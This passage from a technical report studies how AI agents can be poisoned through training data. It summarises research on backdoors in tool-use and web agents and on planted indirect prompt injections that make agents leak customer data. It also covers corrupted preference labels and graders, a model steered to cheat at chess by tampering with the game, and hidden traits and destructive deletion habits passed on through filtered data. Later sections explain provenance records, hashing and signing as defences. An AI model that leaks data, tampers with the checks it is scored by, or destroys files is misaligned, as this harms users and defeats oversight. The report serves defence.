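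Larger models were not safer. When 5% of the tool-use data was poisoned, the attack succeeded 47% of the time in a model with 3 billion parameters and more than 99% of the time in models with 7, 14 and 32 billion.

The second row of the table concerns a developer who downloads a compromised model and fine-tunes it on clean data. In browsing, the clean data came from the same collection that the researchers had poisoned, which should have given it a good chance of overwriting the backdoor. The researchers had planted these backdoors with very high poisoning rates, 50% in tool use and 25% in browsing, so a backdoor planted with only 100 recordings might fade faster. Even so, the pump manufacturer can't assume that fine-tuning on its own demonstrations will remove a backdoor from someone else's base model.

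### What a poisoned environment adds

In environment poisoning, the attacker plants instructions in the tools or web pages that a teacher model uses while generating training data, without editing the dataset directly. Boisvert and colleagues put instructions in the replies of what looked like a compliance-logging tool and in hidden parts of web pages. When the teacher followed them, its recorded run became an example of an agent reading the planted text and leaking data. This produced 200 poisoned samples among 4,000 in tool use and 1,242 among about 54,000 in browsing, where the recordings also had to pass checks by the labelling and scoring models.

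The planted text is an indirect prompt injection, so it might have worked on the student without any training. When tested before fine-tuning, the student followed the same text 17% of the time in tool use and 41% in browsing. After fine-tuning, the figures were 100% and 91.65%. The training made the student much more vulnerable to the attack and stored that vulnerability in its weights.

Some of the increase could come from learning to browse competently, which might by itself make a model better at carrying out instructions it finds on a page. The baseline is the student before any fine-tuning, when the web model completed only 0.6% of its ordinary tasks. A student fine-tuned only on clean recordings would be a better baseline.

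The experiment also used the whole injected instruction as the trigger. It therefore shows that a student can learn to obey a particular piece of malicious text, but not that an innocent phrase from the same page would later trigger the behaviour. Software that removes instructions from incoming pages might therefore still stop the attack at run time. In the purchasing agent's case, a supplier's planted text would fool the teacher a few times during recording and then fool the deployed agent on almost every visit.

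### Why good scores and more training don't help

Poisoned students often appeared to have been trained successfully. In the environment-poisoning experiments, their task success rate rose from 22.6% to 43.8% in tool use and from 0.6% to 16.3% in browsing. It rose because at least 95% of the recordings were good demonstrations, and most of the bad ones also taught the student something about the task. The rates were close to those of students fine-tuned on clean data, so a developer who measured only task success would have no reason to suspect poisoning.

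This works only when the malicious action is compatible with the task. Boisvert and colleagues also trained a web agent to go to an attacker's website when it saw the trigger. That attack succeeded 69% of the time, but the agent then completed only 5% of its tasks. Testing for task success helps detect sabotage if the test contains the trigger, but it is much less useful for detecting leaks.

Reinforcement learning on clean tasks didn't remove the backdoor either. The researchers took a tool-use model trained with 5% poison and gave it 200 clean shop tasks, with a reward of 1 for completing a task and 0 for failing. Over three passes, the task success rate rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, while the attack success rate went from 99.7% to 99.6%. The training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the agent attempt each task several times and gives attempt *i* a score relative to the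 others:

A<sub>*i*</sub> = (r<sub>*i*</sub> − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

Here r<sub>*i*</sub> is the attempt's reward. If an attempt's score is positive, training makes its actions more likely. Suppose one attempt leaks the customer's address and then completes the order, and another only completes the order. Both have a reward of 1, so they get the same score, and training reinforces the leak as much as the legitimate actions.

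Boisvert and colleagues attribute their result to outcome-based rewards, which don't check individual steps. But none of the 200 tasks contained the trigger, so the agent probably produced few or no leaks to penalise. Even a grader that inspected every step might have left the backdoor in place. Removing it through reinforcement learning would probably require both a grader that penalises bad steps and tasks that trigger the bad behaviour. A developer who doesn't know the trigger has no easy way to write such tasks.

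### Corrupted preferences

Preference labels give an attacker a different kind of access, because each label affects the agent through a reward model. A common way to train a reward model is to assume that the probability of a person preferring answer *a* to answer *b* depends on the difference between their rewards:

P(*a* preferred to *b*) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(r(*a*) − r(*b*))</sup>)

Suppose the manufacturer collects 10,000 comparisons from 100 people, and honest labellers pick the better answer 90% of the time. The reward model learns a gap of ln(0.9 / 0.1), or about 2.2, in favour of better answers. If one person mislabels all 100 of their comparisons, the gap falls only to about 2.1.

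Now suppose that person answers honestly except about one bearing supplier, and has labelled 30 of the 40 comparisons that mention it. Only 0.3% of all the labels are false, but just 9 of the 40 labels for this supplier favour the better answer. If the reward model learns to treat this supplier as a separate case, the gap becomes ln(0.225 / 0.775), or about −1.2, and the agent's training will favour worse answers whenever the supplier comes up.

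Having many labellers therefore limits the average damage, but not the damage from a concentrated attack. Assigning comparisons at random helps a lot, since each person would then see fewer than one of the 40 on average. Asking several people to label each comparison helps too. Neither is enough if the attacker can submit whole comparisons, as with some public datasets, because they can then invent the rare case and supply all its labels. *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) attacked preference training by injecting poisoned data.

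### Corrupted rewards and graders

An experiment in *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley et al., 2026) gives some idea of how much a grader alone can change an agent's behaviour. The researchers tried to make a model cheat at ctfish, a chess test that an agent can win only by tampering with the game, for instance by overwriting the position. They searched for a steering vector, a fixed adjustment to the model's internal activity, that maximised a score combining games won with the severity of the cheating, as rated by another model. The original model tried to cheat in 10.9% of games. With the steering vector, it tried to cheat in nearly all of them and won 90.6%.

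The researchers deliberately chose this reward and searched over a single vector instead of training all the weights, so the numbers may not carry over to ordinary reinforcement learning. But the experiment required no demonstrations of cheating.

Graders also select training data. In NNetNav, the grader's scores determine which recordings the student imitates, so a person who can alter the grader's instructions can favour one supplier's site without editing a recording. The manufacturer could keep a fixed set of recordings with known correct scores and run them through the grader after every change. This would catch a broad change in standards, but probably not a rule that affects only a supplier missing from the set.

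OWASP recommends treating feedback datasets and reward functions as controlled assets. Developers should keep every version, restrict who can change them, check that the version in use is the approved one, and assign writing, reviewing and deploying to different people. OWASP gives no measurements of how well this works. These controls should make it harder for one insider to change a grader unnoticed, but they can't correct an approved grader that was wrong from the start, or a false label from someone authorized to give it.

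### Theft and alteration at a data vendor

In a breach at a data vendor, an intruder may copy data, change it, or both. Theft alone doesn't make demonstrations unsafe to train on, because copying leaves the originals unchanged. A report that an intruder downloaded files doesn't show whether the intruder also poisoned them, since the same login may have allowed both. The TanStack attack involved both theft and alteration.

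Theft can also make later tampering easier. Boisvert and colleagues assume the attacker knows how the agent's observations are laid out and which actions it can take, because badly formatted actions would fail. Stolen demonstrations contain this information, and stolen graders would show which behaviour earns a reward.

After a breach, the manufacturer should therefore find out whether the intruder could write to the storage, and compare the vendor's files with a copy or a set of fingerprints made before the intruder got in. Fingerprints made afterwards would match the altered files. If no earlier record exists, someone has to inspect the data itself. Recognising a bad recording is harder than including one in a random check. With 100 bad recordings mixed into 4,000 good ones, a random check of 100 would include at least one bad recording about 92% of the time, but the four safety-screening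 models that Boisvert and colleagues tried on directly poisoned data missed more than 90% of the bad samples.

### Traits in unrelated data

In all of these attacks, the bad records contain a fault, such as a leak or a false label. Model-written data can affect a student model trained on it even when no record has such a fault. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a teacher model a trait, for example by telling it that it loves owls, and had it continue lists of random numbers. After removing anything that referred to the trait, they fine-tuned a student on the numbers, and the student also came to prefer owls.

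van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment and confirmed the main finding. They fine-tuned each student on 10,000 number lists and compared it with a control student, trained on lists from the same model without the trait. The largest effects were for politicians. When the teacher had been told to admire Donald Trump, a student based on the Qwen model named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control.

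The effect was smaller in a student based on Gemma and almost absent in one based on Ministral. Some Qwen students became less likely to name the teacher's favourite animal. Replacing the numbers with chess moves also weakened the effect.

A person reading the lists would have little chance of spotting the trait. When the teacher's trait was a preference for pandas, a simple statistical classifier could barely tell its lists from the control lists, scoring 0.53 where 0.50 is chance. The signal may still be simple in some cases. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that matched only how often it used each number. This kept 40% to 92% of the effect in small Pythia models but 5% to 36% in OLMo models, so most of the signal in OLMo was in something other than frequency.

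### The role of a shared starting point

Cloud and colleagues explain the effect by the fact that teacher and student start from the same weights. A simplified version of the argument runs as follows. Let θ be the shared starting weights and let the teacher's weights be θ + *d*, where *d* is a small change that includes the trait. For a given input, let *J* describe how the model's output changes as its weights change. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about *Jd*. One training step towards the teacher's output, with step size η, changes the student's weights by

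*s* = η *J*<sup>T</sup>*Jd*

and the overlap between the student's change and the teacher's is

*s* · *d* = η |*Jd*|² ≥ 0

The overlap can't be negative for any input. Even when the student is learning only about numbers, it moves in the teacher's direction or at right angles to it, and may pick up some of the trait. If the student started from different weights, it would have a different *J*, and the overlap could have either sign. The argument covers only one small step and doesn't establish how much of the trait the student will gain.

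Most experiments fit this explanation. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen student. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, trained Qwen students on numbers from an OLMo teacher, and the students named the teacher's favourite animal no more often than before. Dubiński and colleagues found that a teacher's skill at counting letters passed to a student with the same base but not to a student from another model family.

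Tang and colleagues show that a preference can pass from teacher to student even when the two models don't share a starting point. They counted how many students ended up with a stronger preference than every control student. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% did, with a median gain among them of 35.3 percentage points. When the two models had different initial weights and had seen their pretraining data in a different order, 19% did, with a median gain of 0.8 points. Transfer between Pythia and OLMo also occurred but was similarly weak. These are small models, with at most about a billion parameters. Using a teacher from another family still looks like a useful way for developers to reduce the risk, but it doesn't guarantee safety.

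*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports a further exception, in which a hidden preference could pass between model families through ordinary prose answers and survive filtering. By default, though, every example in the training sets came from the biased teacher model.

### How fragile the effect is

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that subliminal learning comes from fine-tuning with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. The size of that addition depends on a setting called the rank. In their experiments, the effect was strongest at intermediate ranks, weak at very low and very high ones, and absent when they trained all the weights.

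The effect also depended on the prompt. In one case, a student trained and tested with Qwen's standard opening instruction gave "wolf" as its favourite animal 50.4% of the time. When the test omitted that instruction, the figure was 12.9%, not far above the untrained model's 8.9%.

The word "artifact" now looks too strong, because Tang and colleagues found transfer when they trained all the weights of a small Pythia model. They also needed a much higher learning rate than usual with the simplest training method, so the two results may differ because of training settings. The dependence on the prompt offers limited reassurance, because a company that trains an agent with the same standing instructions it will have in deployment creates the matching conditions in which Nief and colleagues usually saw the strongest effect.

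### Hidden backdoors and unsafe habits

Dubiński and colleagues tested whether a backdoor could pass from teacher to student through number lists, as a harmless, simple trait like a fondness for owls can. They trained teachers to answer in French if the prompt contained a woman's name, and then trained students on the teachers' number lists, which contained no names and no French. The students answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names, compared with 95.5% for the teachers, and on 0.0% of other prompts. Rates for individual students ranged from 15.0% to 38.8% on prompts with women's names.

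The conditions favoured the attack. The students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each possible next token, which contain much more information than the text, and the researchers kept only the half of the lists most characteristic of the teacher. In a version that used only text, they needed 4.5 million lists instead of 90,000, and the rate peaked at 17.0% and ended at 8.5%. A firm that buys recordings normally gets only the text, but a developer that trains small models from its own large one may well use the probabilities.

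The chess-cheating model also transferred its cheating to its students through numbers. These students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with at most 7.3% for control students. This experiment also used next-token probabilities, and the researchers present their results as proof that such transfer can happen, not as an estimate of how often it does.

Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, used more realistic agent data. They trained a teacher model to delete files and accounts even when milder actions were available, recorded it doing safe tasks such as listing directories, and discarded every recording that contained a word related to deletion. Students with the same base model were then trained on the remaining recordings. On tasks where either a destructive or a milder action was plausible, the students chose a destructive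 action first 35.5% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the original model. The students' rate varied from 8.8% to 59.8% across three training runs.

The gap of 34 points overstates how much of the teacher's habit the students inherited, because fine-tuning on short plans can make an agent act hastily regardless of the teacher. Dang and colleagues therefore count as inherited only the difference from a control student, whose teacher learned the same tasks with reversible actions. They report that this general haste disappears when agents can investigate before acting, but the inherited habit remains. In that setting, the students permanently destroyed something in 33.9% of attempts, compared with 6.4% for the original model.

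The rejected recordings were a clearer warning sign than the accepted ones. Of the 400 recordings from each teacher, the filter kept only 64, 127 and 245 for the three biased teachers, but at least 397 for each control teacher. A developer who looked only at the cleaned dataset would miss this difference.

### Recording which model wrote the data

If unremarkable data can carry a trait, the developer needs to know where the data came from as well as what it contains. The record for each batch should identify the model that generated it, including the model's version, its base model, any later fine-tuning and the instructions it was given. A product name alone isn't enough, because products with different names may share a base model, and a product may switch models without changing its name.

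For the pump manufacturer, the most useful entry may be the teacher's base model. If the student comes from an unrelated family, the evidence suggests that most hidden traits will transfer weakly or not at all. If the student is a smaller model from the teacher's family, the manufacturer has more reason to test the teacher's behaviour before training on its recordings. The manufacturer should also note how many recordings its filters rejected. If the commercial model is later found to have a planted habit, the manufacturer could use the record to identify which recordings to withdraw, including those that look harmless.

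## Recording where data came from

Suppose the pump manufacturer learns that an intruder controlled a supplier's website for a week in March. It needs to know which recordings include pages from that site, which datasets include those recordings, and which models it trained on those datasets. A model's weights contain no list of sources, so the manufacturer can trace these connections only if someone wrote them down at the time.

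### Provenance as a graph

A provenance record can be pictured as a graph, a set of points joined by arrows. PROV-O, a vocabulary from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), has three kinds of point. An entity is a thing, such as a web page, a file or a model. An activity is something that happened, such as a crawl or a training run. An agent is whoever or whatever was responsible, including people, organisations and ordinary programs as well as AI agents. The arrows show, for example, which crawl produced a file or which older dataset a new one derives from.

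MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026) defines a machine-readable format for describing datasets and uses PROV-O to record where the data came from. In one example, the record for a data file produced by a web crawl gives the file's address, the time the crawl ended and the organisation responsible. A publisher can attach the same kind of record to a whole dataset, a column or a single value.

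To trace poisoned data, the graph also needs arrows for influence that doesn't involve copying text. For example, a grader can choose which recordings a student model will imitate without adding any words to them. If the arrows track only copied text, a search will miss every model that a corrupted grader affected in this way.

### One page's route into a model

Suppose a distributor publishes a page about a bearing, and a crawler saves it along with its address and the time. Extraction software then discards the layout and keeps the text. The text can still be traced to its source if the address and time stay with it. Anything embedded in the page's other files, such as a photograph's editing history, is likely to be lost during extraction.

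The next step is deduplication. Four other sites carry the same text, so the software keeps one copy and drops the rest. If it also drops the four sites' addresses, a later search for any of them will find nothing, and an investigator may wrongly conclude that the site's text never reached the corpus.

A language model may then rewrite the page. The new version can share too few phrases with the original for any text search to match them, so the rewriting software has to store the original page's identifier, the model it used and the prompt. This record is worth keeping because about two-thirds of the planted claims in Graf and colleagues' test survived rewriting.

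After that, someone mixes the corpus with dozens of others. They may renumber the documents and keep a label for each dataset instead of each page. Finally, training software shuffles everything into batches. The developer can save the exact mixture and order, but a published model typically comes with the names of a few datasets at most.

Most published evidence on where provenance links break concerns the mixing and release of datasets. In *The Data Provenance Initiative*, Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023) traced 1,858 fine-tuning datasets and found that repeated repackaging often obscures the original sources. Volunteers searched about 500 academic papers for the origins of the text, but still had to list "undisclosed web" as a source for 7.0% of the datasets. Developers may keep better records internally, but outsiders cannot check them.

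### What the documentation formats record

The main formats describe different things, so they are less interchangeable than they look.

| Format | What it describes | What it records about origin |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | One dataset | Written answers about why and how people collected the data, what it contains and how they processed it |
| Croissant | A dataset, with optional detail down to single values | Creator, publication date and licence; a PROV-O graph is optional |
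| Data & Trust Alliance standards | One dataset | Source, lineage, date and method of generation, legal rights, privacy and intended use |
| Content Credentials (C2PA) | One media file | Origin, edits and the tools used, in cryptographically secured metadata |
| Bill of materials (CycloneDX, SPDX) | A model or software product | Components such as datasets, with licences and links |

Datasheets, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed, are meant for human readers. They suit a buyer considering one dataset but are much less useful to someone searching hundreds of datasets for a particular website. Mahari and colleagues observe that even thorough datasheets are hard to combine when a model trains on many sources.

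Croissant solves the search problem and is the most widespread of the newer dataset formats. MLCommons published version 1.1 in January 2026, and the Open Data Institute (ODI) counts more than 800,000 datasets with Croissant metadata on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models and datasets. However, a site can generate this machine-readable description from a dataset's existing page, and the provenance graph is not among the required fields, so the count includes datasets whether or not anyone has recorded their origins. Version numbers can also mislead, because the specification advises against changing the version of a continuously growing dataset merely because new data has arrived. A buyer therefore also has to record the date of the copy.

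The Data & Trust Alliance, a consortium of large companies, proposed eight data provenance standards, according to a repost of its announcement, Jotup's *Leading Corporations Introduce Data Provenance Standards*. CMSWire reports that more than 50 organisations helped test them before version 1.0.0. The standards body OASIS (2025) then announced a committee to develop them further, backed by companies including IBM and Microsoft. OASIS's *Invitation to comment on DPS TC's Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0 CSD01* (2026) says the committee's draft went out for public comment in May 2026. Hugging Face's model cards, the pages that describe each model, now incorporate the Alliance's framework, according to OASIS, but publishers may still leave the framework's fields empty.

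Content Credentials are attached to a file and built on a specification from the industry coalition C2PA. They could show the manufacturer that a supplier edited a product photograph, and when. The US National Security Agency issued *AI Data Security* (2025) with American, Australian, British and New Zealand partners. The guidance recommends Content Credentials for tracking media and other data, but warns that they can't establish whether the content is true.

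A bill of materials is a parts list. The CycloneDX format has covered machine-learning models since version 1.5 in 2023, and SPDX added profiles for AI models and datasets with version 3.0 in 2024. The manufacturer might learn from such a list that its base model was trained on a certain web corpus, but probably not which pages are in the corpus. To trace a model back to a website, the manufacturer needs both a bill of materials for the model and a detailed record for each dataset it lists.

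### How complete published records are

Mahari and colleagues made an early measurement of how often dataset licences go unrecorded. They looked up each dataset in 44 popular collections of fine-tuning data on Hugging Face, GitHub and Papers with Code. Depending on the site, 69% to 72% of the datasets had no licence listed. The researchers then searched by hand for the licence each dataset's creators had chosen, which reduced the share with no known licence to 30.7%.

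The researchers also report that the licence information on GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code was too permissive for 29%, 27% and 16% of datasets respectively. These figures include datasets whose creators had set a restrictive licence but for which the site listed none. If we count only licences that a site stated, the shares are about 9%, 16% and 2%. So missing licences were a bigger problem than wrong ones, at least on GitHub and Papers with Code. *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech and Video* (2024) extended the project to other kinds of data.

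A wrong licence doesn't make data dangerous. But publishers and users have legal reasons to get licences right, so records that nobody has a legal reason to keep, such as which pages a document came from, may well be less reliable.

*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined the metadata of 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face and found that only 7.1% listed a training dataset and 29.6% listed a base model. Some models list no base model because their developers trained them from scratch, but every trained model has training data.

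*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) covers only models with more than 100 downloads. An OWASP tool generated a CycloneDX bill of materials for each of 97,940 models, and 39% of the bills named a dataset. The figure is probably higher because popular models are better documented, though the two studies also collected their information differently.

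The average bill of materials scored 54.3 out of 100 for completeness, but the tool gives credit for basic fields that it can fill in for any model, and no model scored below 46.6. On the section about training data, limitations and evaluation, the average was 19.5%. Nearly every bill had a description of the model, but only 211 of those descriptions had any real content. The researchers generated the bills themselves instead of collecting ones that publishers had issued, so the scores measure what publishers disclose and are little help in estimating how many companies use bills of materials.

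Evidence about recordings of agents comes from a few teams that looked closely at particular datasets. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (2026) used a community-compiled set of trajectories from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Of the set's 52,104 rows, 17,642 (34%) contained no steps, and the researchers could not verify which trajectories also appeared in an earlier corpus. *Canonical Procedural Actions* (2026) analyses archived customer-service trajectories but does not establish which benchmark revision or agent configuration produced them.

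*IdeaTrail* (2026), a set of 1,170 trajectories about developing research ideas, includes an audit of its own format. In 723 of the trajectories, at least one tool-call identifier appears more than once, and one identifier appears 36 times. A search that matched results to calls by identifier alone could link a web page to the wrong step. Three datasets are too few to show how common such faults are, but they do show that an investigator can't assume a published trajectory is traceable.

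### The record for one trajectory

Better records would need more fields than most published datasets include. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) lists what someone would need to replay and audit an agent's run. The table adapts that list to one of the manufacturer's recordings, with invented values.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identity | Recording 1187, 5 March, 14:02 to 14:09 |
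| Task and limits | Buy 200 bearings for under €900; obtain two quotes |
| Environment snapshot | Copy of the test ordering system and its database before the run |
| Tools | Version of the browser and order form, with the descriptions the teacher saw |
| Teacher | Exact model version, base model if known, service address and sampling settings |
| Prompts | Standing instructions, the request, and any memory loaded at the start |
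| External pages | Address, time and saved copy of all 14 pages read |
| Steps | Every action and result, including errors and retries, and each change to the database |
| Labelling and grading | Models that wrote the goal and scored the run, their versions, instructions and output |
| Later edits | Who or what changed the recording, when and why, with the earlier version |
| Use | Every dataset version and training run that included the recording |

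An ordinary log may record only part of this information. *A²E* (2026) describes an auditing tool that stores the agent framework, the model, the benchmark, the task identifiers and the random seed used to select the tasks. According to the paper, reproducing a run also requires the same dataset version, model endpoint and settings. Reproducing a run on the live web would require the same pages too, since a supplier may have changed or removed them.

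Developers often trim a recording to the path that succeeded, because that makes a cleaner demonstration. If the teacher read a malicious page, went back and then bought from the wrong supplier, trimming could remove the visit but keep the purchase. The external-pages field should therefore cover the whole run, including pages trimmed from the version the student sees. Edits should be recorded too. The NSA advises storing each lasting change to a data element as a new entry, which also lets an investigator compare the versions.

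The manufacturer can record these fields during the run or try to reconstruct them afterwards. *AgentTrails* (2026) reconstructs provenance graphs from raw logs, whereas an earlier system, PROV-AGENT, builds them by adding recording code to the running agent. Reconstruction is useful for recordings that somebody else made years ago, but it can't restore a page visit that the log omits. The manufacturer should therefore require recording during the run in any new contract.

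### Finding every model a site touched

With such records in place, the search for affected models is simple. It starts with the pages saved from the supplier's site during the week of the break-in and follows the arrows forward:

*A*<sub>0</sub> = pages saved from the site during the break-in

*A*<sub>*k*+1</sub> = *A*<sub>*k*</sub> plus everything with an arrow from something in *A*<sub>*k*</sub>

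The search stops when a round adds nothing new, and the answer is every model in the final set. The arrows have to run from pages to recordings, from recordings to edited versions and datasets, from datasets to models, and from models to whatever they wrote, labelled or graded. A fine-tuned model also needs an arrow from its base model.

Suppose 12 recordings include a page from the site that week. They went into two versions of the training set, and the manufacturer trained three agents on those versions. It then used one of those agents as a teacher for a smaller fourth agent. The search returns all four agents. A text search of the fourth agent's training data might find no mention of the supplier, because that data contains only what its teacher wrote.

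Li, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Roots*, show something similar with real datasets. They started with 83 popular post-training datasets and had language models read the documentation to identify the datasets each one drew on, then repeat the process for those. Experts reviewed uncertain links. The resulting graph had 430 datasets and 971 links. One of the 83, Caco-1.3M, contained 37.95% of the problems in Omni-Math, a mathematics benchmark, although Caco's creators never added the benchmark directly. The problems came in through two other datasets, which had leakage rates of 79.48% and 57.97%. This was an accident, but poisoned examples could spread through the same links.

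The falling percentages also show that a dataset can descend from a contaminated one and still leave out much of the bad material. The search therefore only identifies models that may have a problem, and the manufacturer still has to check the contents of their training data or test their behaviour. Searching the contents alone is slower and can miss rewritten text, so it makes sense to start with the graph and examine only the datasets it identifies.

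### False, missing and excessive records

All of this assumes that the entries are true. Most are just what the publisher wrote, and Li, Shang and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't recover a source that a dataset's creators left out or concealed. Honest mistakes are also easy to make. The opening example in the MLCommons specification has 32-character values in a field for SHA-256 fingerprints, which are 64 characters long in hexadecimal. A check that only tested whether the field was filled in would miss this error.

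To test a vendor's records, the manufacturer could pick twenty recordings at random, ask for the saved pages and compare them with an independent web archive. Some research systems generate a signed bill of materials during training, which makes it harder to invent the data's history later. Neither measure helps much if the vendor's staff entered a false source at the start and no independent copy exists.

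Missing provenance records are harder to interpret than false ones. Content Credentials can be lost when someone takes a screenshot of an image or extracts the text from a document, so a collector should first copy them into the dataset's record. Much untampered data also arrives without any provenance, so treating every missing record as a sign of tampering would mean rejecting most of the available data.

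Model-written text has the opposite problem of too many ancestors. In a sense, a recording by the commercial teacher descends from every page in that teacher's pretraining data. If the search followed every arrow through every model, one compromised site in an old crawl could implicate nearly every model in use. A practical solution is to label the arrows by type and count how many models each path passes through. The manufacturer would first examine models that trained directly on the site's pages or on recordings that include them, and continue through a model only if tests suggest that it picked up the planted behaviour. The record should still keep the more distant links, because subliminal learning can pass on a trait through data that looks harmless.

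Detailed records can also expose people and trade secrets. In the MLCommons example of provenance for single values, each label comes with its annotator's identifier, gender and age. To withdraw one dishonest person's labels, the manufacturer needs only the identifier, which can be a code that only the vendor can match to a name. Recordings of buyers' screens may contain customers' details that the manufacturer later has to delete. Careless deletion could break the links that investigators need, but the manufacturer can preserve those links by keeping an entry with only the recording's identifier and the datasets that used it.

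A vendor may also refuse to reveal its sources or its teacher model. It could instead keep the full record and agree to answer specific questions, such as whether any recording includes a given site in a given week. The buyer would learn which recordings to withdraw without seeing the rest of the record. This works only while the vendor is honest and still in business, so a cautious buyer might ask the vendor to leave a sealed copy with a third party.

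A developer that trains on trillions of tokens can afford to store basic records of where its data came from. A corpus of 11 trillion tokens would contain about 11 billion documents of 1,000 tokens each. If an address, a date and a few identifiers take 200 bytes per document, the records need 2.2 terabytes, compared with roughly 44 terabytes for the text itself. Carrying the identifiers through every step of deduplication and rewriting takes more engineering, and saving a full copy of every page and each intermediate version would multiply the storage.

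Recording provenance also takes labour, especially for old datasets with poor documentation. *CroissantMiner* (2026) addresses the automatic extraction and validation of Croissant metadata. This could reduce the work, but extraction can't supply facts missing from the documentation.

Developers can reduce the cost further by keeping more detailed records for some data than for others. Post-training data should have the full set of fields, because there is little of it and a hundred bad recordings were enough to plant a backdoor in Boisvert and colleagues' tool-use agent. Even with a one-megabyte screenshot for each step, 4,000 recordings of 40 steps each would take only 160 gigabytes. For ordinary web text, a developer could keep one record per site and crawl date instead of one per page. After a break-in at a site, the developer would have to discard everything from that site and date, including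 pages the attacker hadn't changed, but that loss would rarely matter in such a large corpus.

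## Proving that data has not been changed

A provenance record is useful only if nobody has secretly altered it or the data it describes. Cryptography can provide strong evidence of this with little computation. It is much harder to show that a developer trained a model on exactly the data it lists.

### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 32-byte hash. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one character gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash. If the pump manufacturer hashes its demonstrations on the day they arrive, it can hash them again before training to see whether any have changed.

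This check fails if an intruder can rewrite both a recording and its stored hash. The manufacturer could keep the hashes on a separate system or rely on a digital signature. The signer's software computes a signature from the file's hash and a private key, which the signer keeps secret. Anyone may have the matching public key and use it to check that the signature matches the file and that someone with the private key made it. The manufacturer has to trust that the public key is the vendor's and that nobody has stolen the private one. If each person signs their own revisions, as the NSA recommends, the manufacturer can also trace a bad change to one key.

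Hashing takes little compute, even for a pretraining corpus. If one processor core hashes a gigabyte per second, it can hash 44 terabytes of text in about 12 hours, and a hundred cores would need about seven minutes.

### One record among a million

A Merkle tree combines the hashes of many records into one. Software hashes each record, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating the pairing until a single hash, called the root, remains. A dataset of 1,048,576 records (2<sup>20</sup>) takes 20 rounds of pairing. The root is 32 bytes long, but changing any record would change it.

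Suppose the vendor has published the root and wants to prove that a particular recording belongs to the dataset. It sends the recording and the hash that was paired with it at each of the 20 levels. The buyer hashes the recording, combines the result with the first hash supplied, hashes again, and continues up the tree. If the final result equals the published root, the recording was in the dataset. The proof is small:

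log<sub>2</sub>(1,048,576) = 20 hashes

20 × 32 bytes = 640 bytes

Doubling the dataset adds only one more hash, and the buyer doesn't need to see any other recording. This would suit a vendor that wants to keep most of its data private but has to answer questions about specific recordings.

To prove that a record is absent, the vendor can sort the hashes before building the tree, then show two neighbouring entries between which the missing hash would have to fall. The buyer also needs evidence that the whole list is sorted. Even then, the proof covers only exact copies, so a vendor could truthfully prove that a malicious page is absent while the dataset contains the same page with one extra space.

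### Append-only logs

A root describes a dataset at one moment. A developer can record later changes in a log where each entry includes the hash of the previous entry. If someone edits an earlier entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry.

The operator of a hash-chained log could edit an old entry and recompute every hash after it. Outsiders can detect this only if they have kept a recent hash from the original log. Public transparency logs make the comparison easier by arranging entries in a Merkle tree, so the operator can prove with a few hashes that today's log still contains all of yesterday's entries. A dishonest operator might also show different logs to different customers, who would have to compare root hashes with each other to find out.

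Append-only logs can conflict with a duty to delete personal data. One solution is to put only hashes in the log and store the records elsewhere, where the developer can delete them. The developer should add a random value to each record before hashing it, and delete that value along with the record. Otherwise, someone could recover a short entry, such as a phone number, by hashing every possible number.

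### A page that changes after listing

Suppose a dataset publisher lists a web page along with its hash. The page's domain later lapses, and an attacker buys it and replaces the text, as in the attack that Carlini and colleagues studied. A developer who then downloads the page will get a different hash and discard the page. The attacker has no practical way to write a new page with the old hash.

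The hash would not help if the attacker already controlled the site on 3 March. The publisher would have hashed the malicious text, so every later download of that text would pass the check. If the site's owner then regained control and restored the original page, the check would reject it.

For a broad web crawl, there usually isn't an earlier approved version to hash. A developer can hash each page when saving it, but this reveals only changes made after that. The NSA suggests looking for agreement between sources, for example by accepting an image and caption only if the pair appears on many different websites. This makes an attack harder if the websites are independent.

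### Signing each step

Between collection and training, software extracts, deduplicates and filters the data, so the files are supposed to change. in-toto, an open framework for securing software supply chains, can record these changes. Whoever carries out a step signs a statement containing the hashes of the step's inputs and outputs. The project's owner signs a plan that specifies the required steps and who may sign for each. A checker can confirm that the output of each step is the input of the next. If an intruder replaced the filtered corpus just before training, the hashes would not match.

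Under SLSA, the framework behind the attestations in the TanStack attack, the build system signs a statement of what it produced and from which source. SLSA's stricter levels require the build system to keep the signing key away from the project's build scripts. Users therefore have to trust the build system and anyone who can start a build on it, and the TanStack attackers abused that trust. A signature on a data filtering step shows who ran the filter and what it produced, but not whether it removed the right documents.

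Model signing protects the finished weights. The developer hashes every file in the model and signs the list of hashes. The manufacturer can then check that its base model is the one the developer released and not a backdoored copy uploaded under a similar name. But a developer can unknowingly sign a model that contains a backdoor. Signing happens before and after training, so it shouldn't slow down the training.

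### Attestation from trusted hardware

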